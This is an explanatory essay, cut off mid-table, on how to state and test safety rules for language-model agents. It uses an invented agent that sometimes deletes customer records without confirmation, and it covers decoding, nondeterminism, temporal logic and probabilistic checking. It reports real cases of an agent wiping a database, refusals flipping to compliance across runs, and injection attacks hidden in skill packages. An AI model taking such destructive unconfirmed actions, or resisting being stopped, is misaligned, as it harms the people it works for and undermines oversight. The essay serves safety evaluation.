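# Should agent safety hold on every sampled run or on most of them?

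## What a run is and what counts as a violation

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act on a computer, for example by reading files, querying a database, sending messages or running commands. Two attempts by the same agent at the same task can go differently, and one may cause harm while the other does not. "The agent is safe" can therefore mean three things, and an agent can satisfy one but fail another: that no attempt could ever cause the harm, that no attempt will cause it during a particular period of use, or that harmful attempts are rarer than some stated figure.

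We use one invented example throughout. An office agent has access to a company's customer database, and employees ask it to update addresses, answer queries and clean up duplicate entries. It must never delete a customer record unless an employee has confirmed the deletion first. It breaks this rule in 1 run in 2,000. Similar accidents have been reported outside invented examples. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

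### How an agent produces a run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary software then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text.

The agent runs a second loop around this one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the outer loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the agent program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, which may take hundreds of calls. Some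 of those calls change files or databases, and these changes may matter more than the final message.

A run is one complete execution of this loop on one task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a sequence: the initial instructions, the model's first output, the environment's first response, the model's second output, and so on to the last response. The environment's responses belong to the run because every later output depends on them. (Other papers call a run a rollout, a trajectory or a trace.)

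### Decoding settings

Decoding settings are the rules for picking a token from the model's probabilities. Suppose the office agent has found two records for one customer, one flagged for removal, and its next token will determine what it does. For simplicity, assume only three tokens are possible: "ask" with probability 70%, "archive" with 25% and "delete" with 5%.

Sampling at temperature T raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that a fixed k can admit nonsense when one or two tokens are far more probable than the others, and can exclude reasonable choices when many are about equally likely. Top-p sampling instead varies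 the number of tokens, keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, always takes the most probable token.

| Decoding settings | ask | archive | delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.5% |
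| Temperature 2 | 53.6% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 53.6% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 2 | 62.6% | 37.4% | 0 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature alone makes "delete" more or less likely but never impossible. Top-k, top-p and greedy decoding can remove it, and then no run deletes the record at this point. The order of these steps can also matter. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature doesn't change their ranking, whereas top-p depends on the probabilities, which temperature does change. In the table, applying the same two numbers in opposite orders gives either a 1-in-7 chance of deletion or none. The default order differs between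 programs, so a report that lists only the numbers may not show which runs were possible.

Users of some commercial models cannot change these settings. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. A test of an agent built on one of these models therefore measures the agent's behaviour under the provider's defaults.

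### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding often does not give the same text every time for the same prompt, although in theory it should. Anthropic has warned in its developer documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why a model can return different text for the same prompt. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, the batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the fastest routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Because computers round the result of every addition, changing the order can change the last digits of the sum. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, it can swap them, and the model then continues a different text. He also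 showed that a server given exactly the same set of requests repeats its results exactly, which rules out the cause many engineers had blamed for the variation in generated text, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

He requested 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, these routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

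Hardware also affects greedy outputs. Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, got different greedy outputs when they changed the type of graphics processor, the number of processors or the batch size, and found that calculating with more digits removed nearly all of the difference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a remedy for SGLang, a program for serving models, but such remedies are far from universal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) criticized test procedures for still assuming that greedy decoding is reproducible.

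A small early difference between two runs of an agent can change the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 programming tasks, half of them at temperature 0. Two of the temperature-0 runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, flipped between refusal and compliance across random seeds. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% did.

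So greedy decoding does not make an agent repeatable or safe. In the office example, it prevents the deletion because "ask" is the most probable token. In another situation, "delete" may be the most probable, and greedy decoding will then choose it nearly every time.

### The tree of runs

All the possible runs from one starting point form a tree. It branches wherever the model could produce a different token or the environment could respond differently, and each path from the root to a tip is one run. The office agent's tree starts with a request to clean up one customer's duplicate entries. The full tree is far too large to draw, but a few branches are enough to show where the violation occurs.

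```
clean-up request
├─ search by e-mail address (80%) ......... no violation
└─ search by name (20%)
   ├─ no old removal flag (50%) ........... no violation
   └─ old removal flag on a record (50%)
      ├─ ask (70%) ........................ no violation
      ├─ archive (25%) .................... no violation
      └─ delete (5%) ...................... VIOLATION
```

Multiplying the probabilities along the bottom path gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 run in 200. If clean-up requests make up a tenth of the agent's runs and no other task leads to an unconfirmed deletion, the agent breaks its rule in 1 run in 2,000.

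Three sources of variation enter this calculation. Token sampling determines whether the agent searches by name and whether it deletes. The environment determines whether the old flag is still there, since an overnight job may have cleared it. The mix of tasks and users determines how often a clean-up request arrives. Small rounding differences in the server belong with token sampling because they affect which token is chosen. They also matter above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they noticeably shift probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but barely change those close to 0 or 1.

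Researchers can hold some sources of variation fixed to see what the others contribute. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, resets the software to an identical state before each run. One model's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 (out of 1), so the cause was probably on the model's side. Outside the laboratory, nobody resets the environment, so even an agent on a deterministic server would find a different database from one day to the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, delays and ambiguous task descriptions among the reasons that results differ across repeated trials.

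### Safety and liveness properties

The standard distinction between types of rules about a run comes from computer science. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

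Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P. The violation therefore occurs at an identifiable point. The office agent's rule is a safety property because a run breaks it as soon as an unconfirmed deletion goes through. Restoring the record from a backup repairs the damage to the company, but the run still counts as a violation.

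A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. For example, the office agent might be required to eventually carry out every deletion an employee has confirmed. If it has made 400 tool calls without doing so, it might still do so on the 401st, so a violation can't be established from any finite log. Operators who want a testable requirement set a deadline. Requiring the deletion within 50 tool calls of the confirmation is a safety property, because the log shows a violation once the 50th call passes without the deletion.

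Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The split is useful for agents because safety alone is easy to satisfy, since an agent that does nothing never deletes a record. A low violation rate should therefore be read alongside some measure of whether the agent does its job. The rest of the discussion concerns safety properties.

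### Judges, clean runs and the violation probability

A violation is an event in a run that breaks the stated safety rule. The judge is the program, model or person that labels each run as safe or as a violation. For the office agent, a short program can find every deletion in the database log. It is harder to tell whether an employee confirmed a particular deletion, because "Yes, go ahead" may have referred to another record. A person or a language model has to read the conversation to find out.

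Language-model judges add variation to the results. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, measured this by sending the same recorded runs through its judge three times. For an agent built on GPT-5.4, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points from judging alone, compared with 1.21 points across repeated runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, at least 9 of the 81 flips recorded for one model at temperature 0 came from the judge. Noise of this size hardly matters for success rates around 40%, but it could obscure the rate of an event that occurs in 0.05% of runs.

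A clean run is a test run in which testers found no violation, though one may have occurred. If the office agent's judge misses one in five unconfirmed deletions, testers will observe violations in 1 run in 2,500 and count the runs with missed violations as clean.

The violation probability p is the chance that a single run contains a violation, given stated decoding settings and a stated source of tasks. A run with three unconfirmed deletions counts once. The settings and task source are part of the definition because changing them can change p even if the model stays the same. For the office agent, p = 1/2,000 = 0.0005.

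### Three readings of "the agent is safe"

On the strictest reading, an agent satisfies the rule only if its tree of runs contains no path with an unconfirmed deletion, however improbable. Alpern and Schneider use this reading when they say a program has a property, and temporal logic, a family of formal languages for rules about runs, can state it exactly. The office agent fails because its tree contains such a path. Almost any agent that samples by temperature alone and has a working delete command also fails, because temperature sampling leaves every token some probability. To meet this standard, the decoding settings or something outside the model must remove every violating path.

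A second reading is that no run in a particular deployment violates the rule, where a deployment is the set of runs someone will actually carry out. An office that uses the agent for 100 runs in one afternoon will probably see no violation. An office with 200 runs a day should expect one about every ten days. Nobody can check this claim until the deployment is over, though one can estimate beforehand how likely it is to hold. Even if a deployment ends without a violation, the agent may still be capable of one that didn't occur in those runs.

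Under the third reading, an agent is safe if the probability that a run violates the rule is at most a stated limit. The office agent meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 but not one of 1 in 10,000. This result holds only for the mix of tasks used to calculate the probability. At a company where clean-up requests made up half of the work instead of a tenth, the same agent would break its rule in 1 run in 400 and fail the 1-in-1,000 limit too.

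## Safety on every possible run: linear-time and branching-time rules

On the strictest reading, "the agent is safe" means that every path in the tree of runs is safe. Two temporal logics can express this. A rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run, and an agent satisfies the rule if every one of its runs does. A rule in computation tree logic (CTL) describes a point in the tree and the runs that branch from it. Either logic works for a plain prohibition like the office agent's, but only CTL can express a rule such as "someone can always still stop the agent".

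### Writing the office rule in both logics

Both logics start from statements that are true or false at each step of a run. For example, let a step be one tool call or one message from an employee. "Confirmed" is true at the step where an employee confirms the deletion of a particular customer record, and "deleted" is true at the step where the deletion goes through. LTL combines such statements with "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds four operators for time.

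| Operator | Name | True at a step of a run if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at the following step |
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | globally | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | until | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

For each record, the office rule is (¬deleted U confirmed) ∨ G ¬deleted, which means that either the record is not deleted until a confirmation arrives, or it is never deleted. The second part is needed because U requires the confirmation to arrive at some point, so under the first part alone, a run in which nobody mentions the record would break the rule. The company needs one such formula for each record. Together they can be written as G ¬bad, where "bad" is true at any step where a record is deleted without an earlier confirmation.

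CTL uses the same four operators but puts a path quantifier directly in front of each one. A means "on all runs from here" and E means "on at least one run from here". AG ¬bad means nothing bad happens at any step of any run, and EF bad means at least one run leads to something bad. AG ¬bad is true exactly where EF bad is false. In the tree drawn for the clean-up request, EF bad is true at the root and false once the agent has searched by e-mail address.

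The rule that "bad" must never hold means the same thing in LTL, where it is written G ¬bad, and in CTL, where it is written AG ¬bad. Under the standard definitions, given in *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026), a system satisfies an LTL formula if all paths from its initial states do, and a CTL formula if the formula is true at all its initial states. Both formulas therefore require "bad" to be false at every step of every run.

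### A rule that only CTL can state

Suppose the company also wants to be able to halt the agent at any time. Let "stopped" be true once an operator has halted it. The CTL rule is AG EF stopped, which means that from every state the agent can reach, at least one continuation leads to a halt. The rule can hold even if no operator ever halts the agent. A rule of the same form can require that the agent's work be reversible. If "restored" means that the database is back in its original condition, an agent that erases the only backup breaks AG EF restored at that moment, even if nobody ever wants the old data.

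The obvious candidate LTL rules are too strong. For example, the formula `F stopped` requires an operator to halt every run, so an agent that finishes its work undisturbed would violate it.

No other LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF stopped either, and two small agents are enough to prove it. The first has two states, working and stopped. From "working" it can carry on or move to "stopped", where it stays. The second agent is identical except that its stop button is disconnected, so it works forever. AG EF stopped is true of the first agent and false of the second. If some LTL formula were equivalent to it, that formula would be true of every run of the first agent, including the run in which nobody presses the button. But this is also the second agent's only run, so the formula would be true of the second agent too, where AG EF stopped is false. *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*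 (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) uses such a pair of systems to prove the result for EF alone, and the same pair works for AG EF.

Removing runs from an agent can never break an LTL rule, but it can break AG EF stopped, which requires that a stopped state be reachable from every state the agent can reach. Testers cannot tell from logs of ordinary runs whether the stop button works, because a run in which nobody presses it looks the same either way. They have to bring the agent into a particular state and press the button. AG EF stopped also falls outside Alpern and Schneider's division into safety and liveness, which applies only to conditions on individual runs.

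### A rule that only LTL can state

Some LTL rules have no CTL equivalent. The usual example is FG a, which means that a is true forever from some step onward. Suppose the office agent locks the customer table during a clean-up, and the company requires that every run eventually leaves the table permanently unlocked. If "free" means that the table is unlocked, the rule is FG free.

The closest CTL formula seems to be AF AG free, but it is stricter than FG free. Suppose an agent leaves the table free while it waits for a clean-up request. If a request comes, the agent locks the table for the clean-up, then unlocks it and never locks it again. Every run satisfies FG free, because the table is free either throughout the run or from the end of the clean-up onward. AF AG free is false because it requires every run to reach a state from which no continuation locks the table. The run where the agent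 waits forever never reaches such a state, since a request could still arrive at any time.

This example rules out only one candidate, but Emerson and Halpern proved that no CTL formula is equivalent to FG a. They worked in CTL*, a larger language in which A or E can stand in front of any LTL formula. CTL* can express both AG EF stopped and A(FG free), so LTL and CTL differ in what they can express because each restricts its formulas in a different way.

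### The dispute over which logic to use

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977, as Lamport (2010) recounts in *Temporal Logic*. Three years later Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, compared a linear and a branching reading of the same formulas. In the linear reading, "sometime p" and "not never p" are equivalent, because a run that does not avoid p forever must reach it. The title refers to the branching reading, in which "sometime p" means that every run reaches p (AF p), while "not never p" means only that some run does (EF p). If p is the agent stopping, AF p means that the agent will certainly stop, and EF p means only that it could be stopped.

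Lamport compared a linear-time system with a branching-time one and found that neither could express everything the other could. He concluded that linear time was better for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, and branching time for nondeterministic programs, which can choose between alternatives. Emerson and Halpern accepted his theorems but objected that two particular systems were too narrow a basis for judging linear and branching time in general. They thought linear time was usually enough for checking an existing program, where the aim is to show that something holds on every run. Branching time is needed when a specification has to guarantee that an alternative exists.

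The argument continued for another fifteen years, partly over how long it takes to check a system. Checking time grows in proportion to the formula's length for CTL, but can grow exponentially for LTL. CTL became the dominant language in industry. Its critics argued that engineers found it unintuitive and that it was unsuited to checking a system part by part or combining proofs with simulation. Emerson and Halpern's division still works well for agents, with LTL enough for prohibitions and CTL needed for rules about stopping and undoing.

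### Why almost any violation is possible

Sampling by temperature alone almost guarantees that the tree contains a violating path, which makes AG ¬bad false. The reason lies in softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The argument has four steps.

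1. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability at every point in the text.
2. The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of their individual probabilities, each calculated from the text before it. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so the model can produce any sequence that fits within its length limit.
3. A request to delete a customer record is such a sequence. The model can therefore produce one whether or not an employee has confirmed the deletion.
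4. If the database accepts the request, the record disappears and the run contains a violation.

So EF bad is true wherever the agent still has a working delete command and enough room to write the request. That includes the branch where the agent searches by e-mail address, which the earlier diagram marked "no violation" only because it left out very unlikely tokens. Better training or a sterner instruction changes the scores but leaves them finite, so the violation becomes rarer but remains possible.

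A possible run can be extremely improbable. If a deletion request takes 20 tokens and each has a probability of one in a million, the request has a probability of 10^-120. An agent that ran a billion times per second for the age of the universe would complete fewer than 10^27 runs. AG ¬bad is false for this agent, and also for one that deletes a record in 1 out of 200 clean-ups. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can distinguish the two agents because it replaces CTL's "all" and "some" with a bound on the probability.

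In practice, computers round very small softmax probabilities to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at temperature 1, this happens to any token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest. Real trees therefore lack some branches that softmax allows. A safety claim can't rely on these missing branches, because rounding removes whichever tokens happen to score very low.

The same argument makes some rules too easy to satisfy. If "stopped" included the agent ending its own run, AG EF stopped would be true of almost every agent, even one that ignored its stop button, because the model could always happen to write its closing message. A rule for the button has to refer to the operator's action. AG(pressed → AX stopped) requires that whenever someone presses the button, the agent has halted by the next step on every run. LTL can express this as G(pressed → X stopped). Also requiring that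 the operator can always press the button, AG EX pressed, needs CTL.

### Removing branches from the tree

Top-k, top-p and greedy decoding give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, so the first step of the argument fails. Restricting what the tools accept makes the fourth step fail.

| Setting | What it removes | When AG ¬bad holds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | Nothing | Never, while the tools accept unconfirmed deletions |
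| Top-k or top-p | Low-ranked tokens | If every unconfirmed deletion request, in every reachable state, needs a removed token |
| Greedy | Every token except the most probable | If no reachable text leads the model to put such a request first |
| Tools that refuse unconfirmed deletions | The deletion itself | Always, if the agent has no other way to delete records |

In the office example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both removed "delete", which had a probability of 5%. But with another customer's records, the probabilities might be 45% for "ask", 35% for "delete" and 20% for "archive". With the same settings, top-k would keep "delete" and raise its probability to 44%, and top-p would keep all three tokens.

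Top-p always keeps a token whose probability is greater than 1 − p, because the tokens ranked above it cannot add up to p. Top-k always keeps a token whose probability is greater than 1/(k + 1). With p = 0.9 that means any token above 10%, and with k = 50 any token above about 2%. Truncation therefore removes only tokens that were already improbable at that point, so it can eliminate rare mistakes but not ones the model is likely to make. It also makes the remaining tokens somewhat more probable.

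Truncation can usually block a violation only at the first token or two of the request. Once the model has written the beginning of a delete command, the rest of the command and the record number usually rank near the top, so truncation usually keeps them.

Under greedy decoding the tree of possible runs still branches, because employees can type different messages, the database can return different results, and rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Establishing AG ¬bad requires showing that no such difference ever makes the model choose an unconfirmed deletion, and testing a few thousand prompts does not show this.

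Permissions are easier to reason about. Suppose the delete command checks a log that the agent cannot edit, and runs only if the log contains the employee's confirmation. The model can still output any request, but an unconfirmed one has no effect. A proof of AG ¬bad can then be based on a short program and the access rights around it, without considering the model's probabilities. The proof must cover every way to delete a record. Because the office agent cleans up duplicates, it may also have a "merge" command that discards one of two records, or permission to send its own queries to the database, and either could bypass the check.

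### Temporal logic in agent evaluations

Evaluations of agents already use both logics, though on recorded runs and not on the whole tree. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that do chores in simulated homes. One of its rules, G(OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, KitchenPaper)), requires that kitchen paper is never near the oven while the oven is on. Another requires that a stove, once on, is eventually turned off.

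SENTINEL has three stages. The model first translates safety rules from English into LTL, and a program compares its formulas with reference versions. The model then writes a plan, which a checker tests against the LTL rules. In the third stage, a simulator executes the agent's actions several times, and the evaluation merges the resulting runs into a tree and checks CTL formulas on it. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 76.4% of the rules correctly and produced safe plans 91.9% of the time, but only 55.0% of its executed runs were safe. The plans and the executed runs came from different simulators and tasks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of execution. Still, an acceptable plan can go wrong when it is executed. In one set of tasks, the agent had to carry a lit candle across a bathroom, and the movement software, which did not account for fire, moved the agent past towels. None of GPT-5's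 100 runs on these tasks was both successful and safe.

Zhan and colleagues say they did not check a complete model of the agent because a realistic home has too many states, the agent's observations cannot practically be encoded as logical states, and there is no usable model of the language model's output probabilities. They state that their method detects violations but gives no formal guarantee.

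They also used only the A quantifier. On a tree built by merging the shared beginnings of recorded runs, AG ¬bad is true exactly when each of those runs satisfies G ¬bad, so for prohibitions CTL gives the same verdict as LTL. Checking 100 runs was faster on the merged tree, taking 0.82 seconds instead of 18 seconds one run at a time, because the tree stores each shared beginning only once.

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RAS-Eval, a benchmark of 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks on agents that use tools. RAS-Eval records a run's tool calls and the facts about the computer that the rules depend on, such as whether a certain file exists. A program converts the record into a model for nuXmv, a widely used model checker, which tests it against LTL formulas. The formula language also includes operators that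 refer to the past. One of these, O, means "now or at some earlier step", so the office rule can be written as G(deleted → O confirmed), which is simpler than the version with U.

Model checking usually searches all the behaviours of a system. Here the model has only one path, which consists of the recorded steps in order, followed by a final state that repeats forever. nuXmv can therefore prove that this run satisfied the rule, but not that the agent's other possible runs would. RAS-Eval also evaluates runs after they end, unlike ProbGuard and similar systems, which try to intervene while the agent is working.

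Checking every step finds violations that other methods miss. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, an agent runs a script that secretly creates a forbidden folder, and a later step removes it. The folder is absent from the final state, but the run has still violated a rule of the form G ¬exists. In attacks hidden inside downloaded skill packages, the full check found a violation in 94.5% of runs, compared with 20% when it was given only the computer's final state. The LTL verdicts also stayed the same when the researchers reworded or shortened the transcripts without changing what the agent had done. A language-model judge changed its security verdict on 25.4% of the runs under at least one such edit.

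These results support using temporal logic as a judge, but it still depends on the rules people give it. RAS-Eval checks only for the harms its formulas describe, and the researchers had to revise 128 of the 956 automatically written formulas that check ordinary task completion.

### What a few sampled runs can support

SENTINEL's final stage ran each task five times. Suppose testers do the same with the office agent's clean-up request, for which 1 run in 200 contains a violation. All five runs will be clean with probability 0.995^5, or 97.5%. The checker will then report that AG ¬bad holds, which is true of the tree of five runs but false of the agent. With 100 runs, it would still report this 61% of the time.

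The A in AG ¬bad refers to all runs in the tree the checker receives. If that tree consists of five recorded runs, A covers only those five, and a pass is no stronger evidence than five separate clean logs. But a single run with an unconfirmed deletion proves that AG ¬bad is false for the agent under the tested settings, provided the judge labelled the run correctly.

SENTINEL's published safety scores use another measure, the percentage of runs without a violation. GPT-5.5 scored 67.3%. If every task had the same violation probability and the runs were independent, all five runs would be clean on about 14% of tasks. If each task were either always safe or never safe, the figure would be 67%. The average alone does not determine where the agent falls between these two figures, and five clean runs on a task do not rule out a violation elsewhere in its tree.

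AG EF stopped is even harder to test by sampling. If nobody presses the button in five recorded runs, the merged tree contains no halt, and a checker will report the rule as false even if the button works. Pressing the button once and seeing the agent halt proves EF stopped for the state the agent was in at that moment, but not for other states, such as one in which it has started a background job that keeps running after the main program halts.

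## Safety with a stated probability

CTL does not distinguish a rare violation from a frequent one because it leaves out the probabilities of the branches in the tree of runs. A Markov chain includes those probabilities, and a PCTL formula can set a limit on the probability of a violation.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain has a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, the probability of moving to each possible next state. Each state's probabilities add up to 1 and don't depend on how the system reached that state. Labels such as "bad" mark the states where a statement is true, as in CTL.

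The table below gives a four-state chain for the office agent's clean-up request. Unlike in the earlier tree, half of all searches time out, and the agent then searches again.

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| searching | searching (time-out) | 0.50 |
| searching | flagged | 0.05 |
| searching | done | 0.45 |
| flagged | done (the agent asks or archives) | 0.95 |
| flagged | bad | 0.05 |
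| done | done | 1 |
| bad | bad | 1 |

The agent is in "flagged" when it has found a record with an old removal flag, and in "bad" when it has deleted that record without confirmation. "Done" and "bad" lead only back to themselves, the usual way to represent a finished run. One in ten successful searches leads to "flagged", the same proportion as in the tree.

The probability of a finite beginning of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For searching → searching → flagged → bad, this is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125, which is the combined probability of all runs that start this way. Probability theory starts from such sets of runs because a single endless run often has probability zero, as with any particular endless sequence of coin flips. The probability of ever reaching "bad" is the sum of the probabilities of all finite beginnings that end when the run first reaches "bad".

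*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) models text generation as a Markov chain whose state is the whole text so far, since the model's next-token probabilities depend on nothing else. According to *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), the number of states is finite because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. There are still far too many states to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) therefore keeps only the most probable tokens at each step and sends the remaining probability to an extra end state.

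An agent's state also has to include the database and anything else that affects what happens next. Each state in the four-state chain merges a vast number of these detailed states, which is accurate only if the merged states have the same chances of leading to a deletion. If the agent were more likely to delete after several time-outs, "flagged" would have to be split into two or more states. The monitoring system *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a reduced chain of this kind from recorded runs.

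### Calculating a violation probability with PCTL

PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, keeps the time operators X, F, G and U but replaces A and E with a probability operator. P≤0.01[F bad] is true at a state if a run from that state reaches "bad" with probability at most 0.01. P=?[F bad] stands for the probability itself.

PCTL formulas can contain other PCTL formulas. For example, P≥1[G(pressed → P≥0.999[X stopped])] requires that whenever someone presses the stop button, the agent has halted by the next step with probability at least 99.9%. The CTL version in the previous section allowed no failures.

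Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe how to calculate the chance of ever reaching a state. The first step is to find the states where the answer is exactly 1 or exactly 0, which requires only knowing which moves are possible. Here the probability is 1 at "bad" and 0 at "done". Every other state gets an equation in which its probability is the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by the chance of moving to each:

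x_flagged = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

x_searching = 0.50 × x_searching + 0.05 × x_flagged + 0.45 × 0

Subtracting 0.50 × x_searching from both sides of the second equation leaves 0.50 × x_searching = 0.0025, so x_searching = 0.005. This is 1 run in 200, the same as in the tree, because a time-out only delays the outcome. Adding up the paths gives the same result: 0.0025 with no time-out, 0.00125 with one, 0.000625 with two, and so on. The zero for "done" must come from the first step, because the equation x_done = x_done is true for any number.

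P≤0.01[F bad] therefore holds at the start of a clean-up, but P≤0.001[F bad] does not. Clean-ups make up a tenth of the agent's workload. Over the whole workload, the violation probability is 1 in 2,000, which is within both limits.

The position of the probability limit in the formula matters. P≥1[G P≤0.01[F bad]] allows no violations, just like AG ¬bad, although it seems to require only a low risk at every moment. Once an agent is in "bad", its probability of reaching "bad" is 1, which exceeds the 0.01 limit, so the formula is false of any agent that can reach "bad" at all.

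A single run with an unconfirmed deletion disproves AG ¬bad but not P≤0.01[F bad]. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends the distinction between safety and liveness from single runs to trees with probabilities. It shows that an "at most" limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is a safety property of the tree, which means that if the limit is false, the probability of reaching a bad state within some finite part of the tree already exceeds it. In the clean-up, the runs that reach "bad" within three searches have a combined probability of 0.004375, which is enough to refute a limit of at most 0.004. The claim that the probability is less than 0.005 is also false, but no finite part of the tree refutes it, because the total for any finite number of searches stays below 0.005. This is a reason to write limits as "at most". Testers who don't know the probabilities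 have to estimate them from many runs, and a later section covers how many they need.

### Why "probability one" allows no exceptions to a prohibition

A prohibition holds with probability one exactly when no possible run breaks it, where a possible run is one in which every step has a positive probability. *PCTL Expressiveness* (Katoen, 2011) gives a short proof for rules of the form "always a", and the argument works for every safety property.

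1. If no possible run breaks the rule, violations have probability zero, and the rule holds with probability one.
2. Now suppose that some possible run does break it. By the definition of a safety property, this run has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule.
3. This beginning has finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so their product is positive.
4. Every run with this beginning breaks the rule. The violation probability is therefore at least as large as the product, and the rule holds with a probability below one.

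In the four-state chain, one such beginning is a search that immediately finds a flagged record, followed by the deletion. Its probability is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the agent obeys the rule in at most 99.75% of clean-ups.

Any possible violation of a prohibition therefore has a positive probability. An operator can either remove every path that violates the prohibition, for instance with a permission check on the delete command, or accept some positive rate of violations and estimate how large it is.

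Unlike a safety property, a liveness property can hold with probability one and still fail on a possible run. Someone who flips a fair coin forever will eventually get heads with probability one, because the chance of n tails in a row is (1/2)^n, which shrinks towards zero. Yet an endless run of tails is possible. The second step of the proof fails here because after any finite number of tails, the next flip can still be heads. Similarly, the office agent finishes its searches with probability one, although every search could time out. If the company sets a deadline of ten searches, the requirement becomes a safety property, and the agent violates it when the first ten all time out, which happens in 1 run in 1,024.

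Whether a liveness property holds with probability one can depend on the sizes of the probabilities. Suppose an agent works through a to-do list and at each step either finishes a task or adds a new one, until the list is empty. If it adds a task with probability 1/4, the list eventually empties with probability one. If it adds a task with probability 3/4 and starts with a single task, the probability that the list ever empties is 1/3. CTL refers only to possible moves, which are the same in both cases. Katoen uses a Markov chain of this shape to prove that no CTL formula can express "eventually, with probability one".

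The rule for the locked customer table in the previous section was that the table must eventually stay unlocked forever. CTL cannot express this rule, but PCTL can express that it holds with probability one, at least in a finite chain, as P≥1[F P≥1[G free]]. If a clean-up request has a 1% chance of arriving at each step, the formula is true of the waiting agent, because a request will arrive with probability one and the agent never locks the table again after dealing with it.

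### No violation in a particular deployment

The probability that a deployment has no violations depends on the number of runs. If each of N independent runs has violation probability p, the probability of no violations is (1 − p)^N. The expected number of violations is Np.

The office agent's results at p = 1/2,000 depend heavily on N. The last column gives the largest p that leaves a 99% chance of no violation.

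| Runs | Expected violations | Chance of no violation | p needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
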